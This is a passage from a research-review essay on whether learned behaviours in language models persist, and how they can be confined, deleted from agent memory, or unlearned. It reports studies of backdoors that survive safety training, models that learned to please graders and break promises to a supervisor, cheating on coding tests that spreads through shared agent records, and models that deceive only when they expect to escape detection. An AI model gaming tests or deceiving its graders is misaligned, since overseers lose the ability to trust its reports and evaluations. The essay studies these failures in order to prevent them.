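The replication also makes it harder to say when backdoors persist. Hubinger and colleagues had reported that backdoors were more robust in models trained on answers written after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the scratchpad then deleted, but the replication found the opposite. The version that resisted every treatment was one of the small models, and ordinary SFT easily removed the backdoor from three models that other people had trained. Where treatment worked, it used unusually high learning rates and made the models somewhat worse at mathematics and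 following instructions. A planted behaviour can outlast safety training, but whether it does depends on details such as the choice of optimiser.

### When the habit is to please the grader

Cheating may also result from a more general strategy. A model that edits tests may have learned only to edit tests, or it may have learned to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one do the same thing whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

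To test whether a model follows the wishes of the grader or of OpenAI's leadership, the researchers changed what it believed each of them wanted. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but never how a model behaves, so the copies had no described behavior to imitate. If the two copies then act differently, the direction of the difference shows which party the model follows.

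The researchers tried this on checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that used RL to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during RL.

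A second set of tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as RL went on, while their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less. So the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to whatever they believed anyone wanted.

Results from Redwood Research's models suggest a link between cheating and the general strategy of following a grader's preferences. For one choice of coding style, the grader's supposed preference shifted the behaviour of an unmodified 120-billion-parameter model by 33 percentage points on average. The shift was 86 points in the version that had learned to edit tests. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points in the unmodified model and 15 in the version that had learned to edit tests. The documents never mentioned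 editing tests, which suggests that learning a specific cheat strengthened a broader tendency.

This tendency could defeat the usual remedy, which is to penalise cheating. A reward-seeking model can learn that this grader punishes this cheat and stop using it, while keeping the strategy behind it, which has now earned reward again. Premise 3 would then hold in its other form, because the old strategy would still influence what the model does even though the old behaviour hadn't returned. The strategy would also be hard to train away, because two strategies that give the same answers earn the same rewards, so RL doesn't favour one over the other.

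The experiments support only part of this account. They are good evidence that reward-seeking grew during one RL run, but they covered a single family of models and mostly short programming tasks. The documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the study could not test whether such training would have removed the strategy. Earlier work by several of the same researchers provides some related evidence, since it found that training against scheming generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

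Reward-seeking also complicates some of the most encouraging results on bad dispositions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, read its score and tried again. The best methods reduced all ten failures and mostly preserved general ability. They also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best methods did better than the researchers' ideas, but the agents had many attempts and the researchers had only one.

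In a further experiment, an agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the released model's 72%. So for failures that developers can measure, good immediate results may soon take little work. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive RL on other tasks, the kind of training that increased reward-seeking in o3. Their own agents were also reward-seeking. About 2.4% of the methods the agents submitted involved cheating, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance.

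### What decides which layer of training wins

In most of the examples so far, bad behaviour persisted, but *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports that safety training persisted. The study used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters as agents that complete tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests were legitimate but risky. In one, a user asked for an increase in a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but didn't give the new dose. A Qwen model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After DPO on pairs in which the safer course of action was preferred, it asked the user for the dose.

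Plaut then trained the safer models to be more helpful, again with DPO, and measured how much of the safety gain was left:

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Here $S$ is the safety score after each course of training. A value of 0 means that helpfulness training undid all of the earlier safety training, and 1 means that it had no effect on safety. The average was 0.84. With the order reversed, the equivalent figure for helpfulness was 0.11 at one setting and 0.04 at another, so later safety training undid almost all of the earlier gain in helpfulness.

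Safety training dominated the result whether it came first or last, so neither recency nor a general tendency of early training to survive can explain the outcome. The constraint in DPO that keeps a model near its starting point doesn't explain it either, because it applied equally to both stages. Helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated across the examples, which might explain why helpfulness training didn't affect safety, but then safety training shouldn't have affected helpfulness. Plaut offers no mechanism and doesn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

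These results differ sharply from those of Zheng and colleagues, who wiped out a chat model's refusals with ten examples of obedience. One likely reason is that their data contradicted the earlier lesson more directly. Complete obedience is the opposite of refusal, whereas an agent can often be helpful and still check a dose first. The same factor would explain much of the pattern in cheating and backdoors. Training on examples of the old behaviour brought cheating back faster than training on unrelated reasoning did, and a backdoor tends to survive training that doesn't contradict the model's response to the trigger.

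The learning rate of the later training matters too. In the backdoor replication, pirate training at one learning rate removed the behaviour from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as long, so removal did not depend only on the total distance the weights could move.

Earlier training also influences what later RL can teach. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 chat models on feedback from simulated users, half of whom rewarded harmful flattery, such as encouragement to take up smoking to stay thin. When the models learned only from their own answers, earlier safety training gave some protection because it made them less likely to write harmful answers that could be rewarded. Training on answers from other sources bypassed this protection.

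The protection depended on the setting. When playing a therapist, larger models were less likely to exploit the vulnerable users (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm), but when giving general advice, they were more likely to (+0.81). Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to features of the settings, such as the model's role and how openly the prompt revealed which users were vulnerable.

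When He and colleagues applied GRPO directly to the cheating version of Qwen3-4B, its cheating rate stayed at 74.8% and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the model's answers, which left GRPO with too few honest ones to reward. After a single pass of SFT on honest answers, GRPO reduced cheating to 1.3%.

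## Keeping the old behaviour under a condition instead of removing it

Premise 4 is that confining an old behaviour to certain conditions sometimes works less well than removing it. The argument needs this premise because a behaviour may not need removing even if it conflicts with what developers want, survives further training and comes back. The objection is that a large enough model can hold both the old and new behaviours and learn when each applies, just as a British driver in France keeps to the right without forgetting how to drive on the left. For example, a coding model could write the withdrawn library call in old projects and the replacement everywhere else.

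### Whether a model has room for both

*Forgetting in Language Models* supports the objection. It treats forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on old data, so the remedy is to hold those outputs still while the model learns something new:

$$L = L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The second term measures how far the model's probabilities on replayed text have moved from those it gave before fine-tuning, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The developer doesn't need the original training data, because the model can generate the replayed text itself.

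In one test, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000, which drops the thousands. With ordinary training, learning each new task made the model forget the earlier ones, but with self-generated replay it forgot nothing. Two of the tasks require different answers for the same numbers. For example, 700 and 500 make 1,200 in ordinary addition but 200 modulo 1,000. The model can give the right answer because the prompt names the task. Even a tiny network can therefore retain conflicting behaviours if a reliable cue marks each one.

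Replay works only if the model has spare capacity. A model's total capacity is typically 2 to 4 bits per parameter. In one experiment, models with 6 million parameters were pretrained on English and Spanish, then fine-tuned on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter was nearly full, so it lost some English for every gain in Spanish. The smaller Olmo 3 model, at about 840 tokens per parameter, falls between these. But a library call takes far less capacity than a language, so capacity is unlikely to be the main obstacle in alignment.

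The largest model tested had 1 billion parameters. It learned a language for describing computer hardware from about 200,000 examples, and replay prevented almost all of the drop in its scores on three tests of general knowledge.

These results show that one model can hold two behaviours, but not that it will use each in the right situations when a prompt is unlike its training data. Replay also preserves bad habits. If a model cheats, the text it generates for replay may contain cheating. To limit a habit to one condition, a developer would have to replay it only where that condition holds and train the new behaviour everywhere else.

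### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is a way to tie a behaviour to a condition as the model learns it. It is meant for training data that contain something unwanted that the developer can't easily filter out:

1. Identify the unwanted behaviour, such as code that passes the visible test and fails on every other input.
2. Add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for this behaviour, and leave the answers unchanged.
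3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Leave out the instruction when the model is in use.

Two teams found that they were both testing this idea and published it under the same name. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the request makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. The slope for supervised learning given earlier, $1-p$, illustrates this. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its answers to an ordinary prompt and in 90% when the prompt asks it to. The slope is 0.99 without the request and 0.1 with it, so the request makes the push towards cheating about a tenth as strong. The model can also learn to associate cheating with the request.

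Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, half in Spanish and half in French. It then answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model reliably answered in French. They also used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to counter emergent misalignment from insecure code. This greatly reduced misbehaviour on other topics, but the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports reductions from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters.

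In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the expected output. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct solutions more often than before training, presumably because it had still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions. In four of five comparisons, prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also did more to prevent it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was the Qwen model, where inoculation worked even though none of the prompts had made the model cheat before training. Reduced surprise doesn't easily explain that result, so the model probably learned the link between the request and cheating during training.

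In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can make a trait depend on it, including a trait the developer wants in every context. The prompt's meaning still matters, though, because instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well in experiments by Wichers and colleagues.

Both 2025 papers used supervised fine-tuning. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on RL in the company's production coding environments, where models that learned to cheat also became broadly misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation reduced that misalignment by 75–90% and that Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. The inoculated models still learned to cheat in training, but the cheating no longer led to other misconduct.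 Ordinary safety training after the cheating was less effective, removing the misalignment from chat-style tests but leaving up to 70% of it on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

Attempts to repeat this outside Anthropic have had mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used RL to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model until it cheated almost every time. When they trained it with inoculation, it scored about as low for misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit in other open models, but misalignment was rare in most of their tests and the error bars were wide.

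Jose and Stastny also tried to set the condition in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented such cheating as acceptable. The model defended this view even when challenged. But after RL it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents or inoculation. A model's stated view of when a behaviour is acceptable is therefore poor evidence of how later training will affect it.

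### Conditions that nobody chose

Inoculation deliberately leaves the behaviour in the model, so its safety depends on whether the model has learned the condition the developer intended. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated Qwen models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt restored. An increase is expected, because the inoculation prompt is an instruction to act maliciously.

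Harmless prompts can also bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers, all in a distinctive format, that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When a question used that format, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the persona when there was no system prompt. Restoring the instruction brought the persona back almost every time. In some runs, "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought it back. A more specific inoculation prompt worked better, and only prompts very close to it revived the persona.

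Kwon and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They compared the network's internal activations just before it answered with those it had produced on the inoculated training examples. The more similar the activations were, the more misaligned the answers, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The correlation with similarity in prompt wording was 0.67. A prompt that forbids a behaviour may therefore trigger it if the network represents that prompt much like the one that asked for the behaviour. This is only a correlation, but developers could measure this similarity when looking for unexpected triggers.

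Models also learn conditional behaviour without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. This supports half of the objection, since the model easily held both behaviours. But the condition was an accidental formatting cue, and a developer who tested only ordinary questions would have missed the misalignment.

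Better training data can confine the old behaviour more closely to its condition. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt, the model later gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training examples and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, it gave no misaligned answers with harmless or opposite prompts.

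In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) also trained models to behave well without the inoculation prompt. They took the 5% of their training data that showed only good behaviour, repeated it until it made up a quarter of the training, and paired it with varied ordinary prompts. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt. The unwanted behaviour then appeared less often under unrelated prompts in all six of their tests, but on average it still appeared more often than in models trained only on good examples. This is direct evidence for premise 4, because models that had never learned the behaviour did better than models that had learned to confine it. The exception was emergent misalignment, which was slightly rarer in the models that had learned to confine the behaviour.

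Confining an old behaviour also doesn't teach the new one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* studies models that agree with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Placing the inoculation prompt after the user's message reduced agreement by 20.9 percentage points on average, but the models corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of cases. They mostly refused, evaded the question or kept the false answer while seeming to disagree.

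### Three cases

Whether a condition is good enough depends on whether the old behaviour has a legitimate use, whether the model can recognise when that use applies, and what a mistake costs. Suppose the behaviour is appropriate in a share $s$ of requests and worth $B$ each time. The model wrongly withholds it at a rate $\delta$, and wrongly shows it at a rate $\varepsilon$, at a cost of $C$ each time. If removal would be complete and would cost $R$ per request, including any damage to other abilities, keeping the behaviour under a condition is better when

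$$s(1-\delta)B+R>(1-s)\,\varepsilon\,C$$

Programmers who maintain old projects have a legitimate use for the withdrawn library call. The condition is the version of the library that the project uses, which is often written in a file the model can read. If the model sees only a fragment of code, it can ask which version applies or use the replacement by default. A mistake usually causes an error the first time someone runs the code. Suppose that 10% of requests concern old projects, both error rates are 2%, and $B$ and $C$ are both 1. The benefit is then 0.098 and the loss 0.018, so the condition is better even if removal has no other downside. Removal could be better if the maintainers withdrew the call because of a security flaw, since the code would run without an error and the mistake could go unnoticed.

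**Medical knowledge suitable for only some users.** A hospital pharmacist may need to know which combinations of drugs are lethal, but the same answer could help someone to kill. Whether the model should answer depends on who the user is and why they are asking, and it can't verify either. Anyone can type that they are a pharmacist, and the people most likely to lie are those it is most dangerous to answer. If $C$ is 1,000 times $B$ and the other figures stay the same, the model can wrongly answer only about one in 9,000 unsuitable requests before removal becomes the better choice, unless removal has significant drawbacks of its own.

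A provider can do better by checking users' credentials outside the model. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained models to show an unwanted behaviour only when the prompt contained both a request for it and a secret password. Wrong or altered passwords produced much less of the behaviour in all six tests. A provider could delete the password from the messages of anyone it had not verified. One test used dangerous medical advice, which nobody should receive, so it is only indirect evidence about knowledge that experts need. This method also works only while the provider controls the model, because someone who can download the weights can retrain them. Knowledge that could cause mass casualties would therefore have to be removed from an openly released model, or never learned in the first place.

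**The habit of deceiving graders.** The disposition to deceive a grader has no legitimate use, so $s$ is zero and the only reason to keep it is the difficulty of removing it. A developer who wants to repair a weak test may ask a model to exploit it, but that draws on the skill of finding weak tests, and a model that exploits a test on request and reports what it did isn't deceiving anyone. Models can learn to tie cheating to a prompt, at least in simple settings. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it.

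The model may also learn a different condition from the one intended. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested had learned to keep a promise when it believed the grader wanted it to. A model that deceives only when it expects to succeed would be worse, because developers estimate $\varepsilon$ with the same kinds of tests that the model has learned to evade, so they could not distinguish a rate of zero from deception that the tests miss.

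A condition is therefore enough for old code, languages, formats and styles, where the cue is visible and mistakes are easy to notice and correct. It can be enough for restricted knowledge if someone outside the model checks the users, keeps control of the weights and can tolerate an occasional leak. When the behaviour is deceiving graders, a condition can at best limit the damage while training remains imperfect, and premise 4 holds.

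## Dropping memories that an AI agent has stored

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file system or a browser, to work through a task in steps. Many agents also have a memory outside the model, made of text that they add to after one task and read before the next. A stored note isn't part of the weights, but it can act like old structure because a solution that once worked keeps shaping later answers. Deleting the note takes one command and leaves the model unchanged, so premise 5, that removal does more good than harm, is easier to meet here than in the weights.

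### How an agent reuses its notes

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. After a task, the agent saves the request with its solution, or a summary of what it learned.
2. A separate model turns each saved request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects.
3. When a new request arrives, the system ranks the stored ones by how closely their embeddings match.
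4. It puts the best matches into the prompt, where the model uses them as worked examples.

The match between a request $q$ and a stored memory $m$ is commonly

$$\text{sim}(q,m)=\frac{q\cdot m}{\|q\|\,\|m\|}$$

The result of this formula does not depend on whether the memory is still correct. For example, a solution written for last year's version of a library matches a request today as well as it did last year.

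In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. The more closely a new request resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the output stored with it. An agent may therefore copy an old error, save the result and copy it again.

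The researchers compared several ways of managing an agent's stored memories. A strict judge checked each solution against the known right answer, and a lenient judge was a language model that used its own judgment to assess each solution. The figures are the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| Management of the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never add anything | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
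| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what the lenient judge approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, and delete by outcome | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Add what the strict judge approves | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, and delete by outcome | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Deleting by outcome means dropping a memory once the agent has retrieved it a set number of times and the resulting work has a low average score. With the strict judge, this added one to four percentage points. On hospital records and driving, being selective about what to store mattered far more. With the lenient judge, deletion made two of the three agents worse, because the judge sometimes discarded good examples. An agent in real use seldom has the right answers to check against, so the strict results are closer to an upper limit.

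Stored memories can do harm even when they record only successes. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters ten successful past runs for each of 134 simulated household tasks. The model completed 72.4% of the tasks without the runs but only 20.1% with them, because the runs used an older command format. Shortening the runs to about an eighth of their length raised success only to 23.1%, while translating the outdated commands, which changed 19 of 877 lines, raised it to 82.1%. Correcting the memories was therefore better here than deleting them, which would have returned the model to 72.4%. Correction is probably also better for a saved solution whose only fault is a call to a library function that has since been withdrawn.

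*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes another repair, in a game where the direction of a control reverses between levels. In all three runs with the model Opus 5, the agent carried the old direction into a level where it was wrong. In two of the runs, the agent fixed this by replacing the fixed direction in its script with a setting that it had to supply each time, which removed the assumption but kept the rest of the procedure.

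### Old and new values in the same context

Retrieval often brings up an old note and its replacement together. Both are then in the context (the text the model can read at once), where proactive interference can also occur. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 items and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates per item, which ranged from 3 to 400. Until the interference became severe, most wrong answers were earlier values of the same item. Length alone can't explain the drop in accuracy, because with the stream's length fixed, one Llama model was almost always right when it had to report two items but right less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46.

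Telling the models to forget the earlier updates raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points at 100 updates per item, and the errors then clustered around the instruction. Adding a fake exchange that seemed to end the earlier task worked better: Gemini 2.0 Flash performed about as well with 150 updates as it had with 30 to 45 without the exchange. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, and larger ones were less affected by interference, so current models may handle longer streams of updates. Deleting old values before they reach the prompt would avoid the problem, since the model would have fewer values to confuse.

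In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested a simpler conflict on four Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one scenario, a calendar entry gave the right meeting room and an old note gave a different one. The largest model ignored the note when it was plainly out of date. But it followed the note more often as the researchers made it look more current, for instance by dating it later than the calendar entry, and it always followed the version that looked most current. When the researchers resolved the conflict before prompting the models, all four were almost always right.

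### Strategies that survive in a record

Notes can also preserve a strategy that once earned a reward. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Its behaviour on test requests then abruptly got worse, because its memory now linked refunds with high ratings.

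The researchers also wrote 40 cases in which past ratings favoured an action that was bad for the user or the business. Leading models of the time often took that action, some in more than 60% of cases. With no memory, none of them did. Telling the models to treat the memories only as reference lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. This supports premise 4, since keeping the memories with a warning worked much less well than leaving them out. But the cases were designed to mislead, and the comparison dropped every memory, so it doesn't measure how much useful experience an agent would lose.

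A shared record can spread such a strategy between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. The instructions forbade code written to produce the wrong answer. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

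When the agents worked in teams, they could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, where those that had passed the tests were labeled "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid then gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

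The study doesn't test whether clearing the record would end the cheating, and Vaid leaves to future research whether removing even a rejected cheat would stop the spread. The second problem gives a partial answer. Its record was already empty, so clearing the record is not enough if the conversation continues. But the model's weights never changed, so the rise from 32% to 70% must have come from text in the conversation. In a new session with none of that text, the model should cheat no more than the comparison group.

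The remaining 32% needs a different remedy because those agents had never seen a cheat. One likely cause is a sentence in the team instructions stating that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests. Single agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

Marking the cheat as bad gave only partial protection. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated.

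### Choosing which notes to delete

A developer who wants to delete selectively needs a rule for finding the harmful notes. Suppose a coding agent retrieves one note per task and has three in its store:

- **Note A** is a solution for merging customer lists that uses the withdrawn library call. It is 60 days old, and the agent has used it ten times, always successfully.
- **Note B** describes the replacement call. The agent wrote it yesterday and has never retrieved it.
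- **Note C** explains the year-end export. It is 300 days old, still correct, and the agent has used it once.

Today's request is to merge two lists of suppliers. The similarity scores are 0.92 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.20 for C, so the agent retrieves A, writes the withdrawn call and fails. The usual deletion rules would treat the notes as follows:

| Rule | First note deleted | What happens to note A |
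|---|---|---|
| Delete the oldest | C | It stays until it is the oldest |
| Delete the least used | B | It stays, and each retrieval protects it further |
| Delete when average success falls to 50% | None yet | It goes after ten failures |
| Delete what a newer note contradicts | A | It goes when the agent writes B, if the system notices the conflict |

Deleting notes by use removes the correction and keeps the mistake. Deleting them by outcome works, but only eventually, because note A's ten old successes count in its favour long after they have stopped being relevant. If the rule counted only the last five uses, three failures would be enough to delete it.

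Rules based on age or use are mainly useful for saving space. In the hospital agent that Xiong and colleagues tested with the strict judge, deleting rarely used memories cut the store from 1,012 records to 302 without reducing accuracy. Some systems lower a note's score over time and restore it at each retrieval, which would also protect note A. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) warns that simple rules like these can discard important but rarely needed information, such as note C.

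The choice of deletion rule matters more when more of the stored notes are bad. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) found little difference between rules on ordinary household tasks. Reddy then added three failed solutions to the store for every real entry. The share of retrieved notes that were relevant fell from 15.8% to 3.8% when the system deleted the oldest notes first, but stayed at about 17% when it chose what to delete using a score that took success and redundancy into account. The agents still completed 94 of 100 tasks under the first rule and 97 under the second, a difference that could be chance.

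Deleting a memory when new information contradicts it is the only one of these rules that can remove the memory before it causes a failure, but the system has to recognise the contradiction. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later message makes an earlier one outdated without mentioning it. In one, a user says they cycle to work and later reports a broken leg. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions about these scenarios correctly.

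The same study also examined LightMem, a memory system that compares new information with related old notes. LightMem found the relevant old note 60.5% of the time but flagged only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update. For questions directly about the old fact, the outdated note came first in the search results 88.2% of the time.

The researchers' own prototype looks for notes that a new message might invalidate and marks them as stale before anyone asks a question. It raised accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0% with the same underlying model. The prototype keeps the stale notes as history but doesn't let the model treat them as current. *PACMI* (2026) also recommends preserving them, since they can still be useful. A note like A, which still suits old projects, may be better removed from ordinary retrieval than deleted.

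### What remains after deletion

Deleting a note doesn't delete what the agent has written from it. Memory systems often show old notes to the model while it writes new ones, so the content gets copied into summaries and user profiles. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a test in which a system wrote 967 such memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Backups hold more copies, and one version of the memory software mem0 wrote the text of deleted memories into its history table.

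*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that deleting only the original record did not reduce how much of its information could be recovered from summaries. Recovery fell to zero when the system also deleted the summary, replaced it with a marker or rewrote it from the cleaned records. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) likewise found no recovery once the system had removed or rebuilt every summary it had traced to the deleted record.

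A system that hasn't recorded the sources of its summaries must search for the ones to delete, and it may miss some. In *MemCut* (2026), facts that depended on a chain of related notes were the most recoverable after clean-up in 12 of 16 set-ups. The notes behind these facts often share few words with the deletion request, which may be why a similarity search overlooks them.

Repeatedly rewriting a summary can also make an agent perform worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 19 puzzles it could solve without any memory and had it update a set of written lessons after each one, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. A developer who deletes a bad record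 would therefore do better to rebuild the summary from the remaining original records than to keep editing the old summary.

The agent's past actions are harder to trace. Code it wrote from note A remains in the project, where another agent may copy it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), therefore treats deleting a record and preventing it from influencing later actions as separate outcomes that need separate tests. If a developer later trains a model on the agent's logs, the note's content can also enter the weights, and deleting the note itself will no longer remove it. Vaid considers it an open problem whether an accepted cheat that reaches a training set this way would cause lasting misalignment.

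## What machine unlearning means and how it is done

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model resemble one that never learned certain data, knowledge or behaviour. Developers can't delete a habit from a model's weights the way an agent's owner can delete a note, because each training example slightly changes a great many weights that other examples also change. Premise 5 of the argument for removal, that developers can remove old structure with a net benefit, depends largely on how well unlearning works.

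### The right to be forgotten and the retraining standard

The term "machine unlearning" comes from Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, who in 2015 proposed systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly" (quoted in Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*). Most of the early work had a legal motive. As Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *SoK*, Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, often called the right to be forgotten, lets people ask for the erasure of their personal data. But deleting someone's file does not change a model that has already trained on it.

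*A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes Cao and Yang's method, in which the algorithm learns from sums computed over the data rather than from the data directly. A simple spam filter, for example, might need only the number of spam messages that contain each word. To forget a message, the developer subtracts its words from the counts, which leaves the filter exactly as it would have been without that message.

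This method doesn't work for neural networks. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that it needs an algorithm whose queries to the data are fixed in advance, whereas each step of gradient training depends on all the steps before it. Subtracting one example's contribution to step 1,000 would leave step 1,001 unchanged, even though that step would have been different without the example.

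Bourtoule and colleagues define successful unlearning by comparison with retraining. Training is partly random, because the initial weights and the order of the examples vary, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. The definition therefore has to compare distributions of models. Unlearning succeeds if training on all the data and then unlearning the forget set gives the same distribution as training without the forget set from the start.

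Researchers usually settle for an approximate match. The common version, which borrows from the theory of data privacy, requires both of these to hold for every $R$:

$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]+\delta$$

- $D$ is the training data, $S$ is the forget set, and $D\setminus S$ is everything else.
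- $A$ is the training algorithm, so $A(D)$ is the original model and $A(D\setminus S)$ is a model retrained without the forget set.
- $U$ is the unlearning algorithm, which turns the original model into a new one.
- $R$ is any set of possible weights, such as all those with which a model writes a particular library call.
- $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small extra difference on top. If both are zero, the match is exact.

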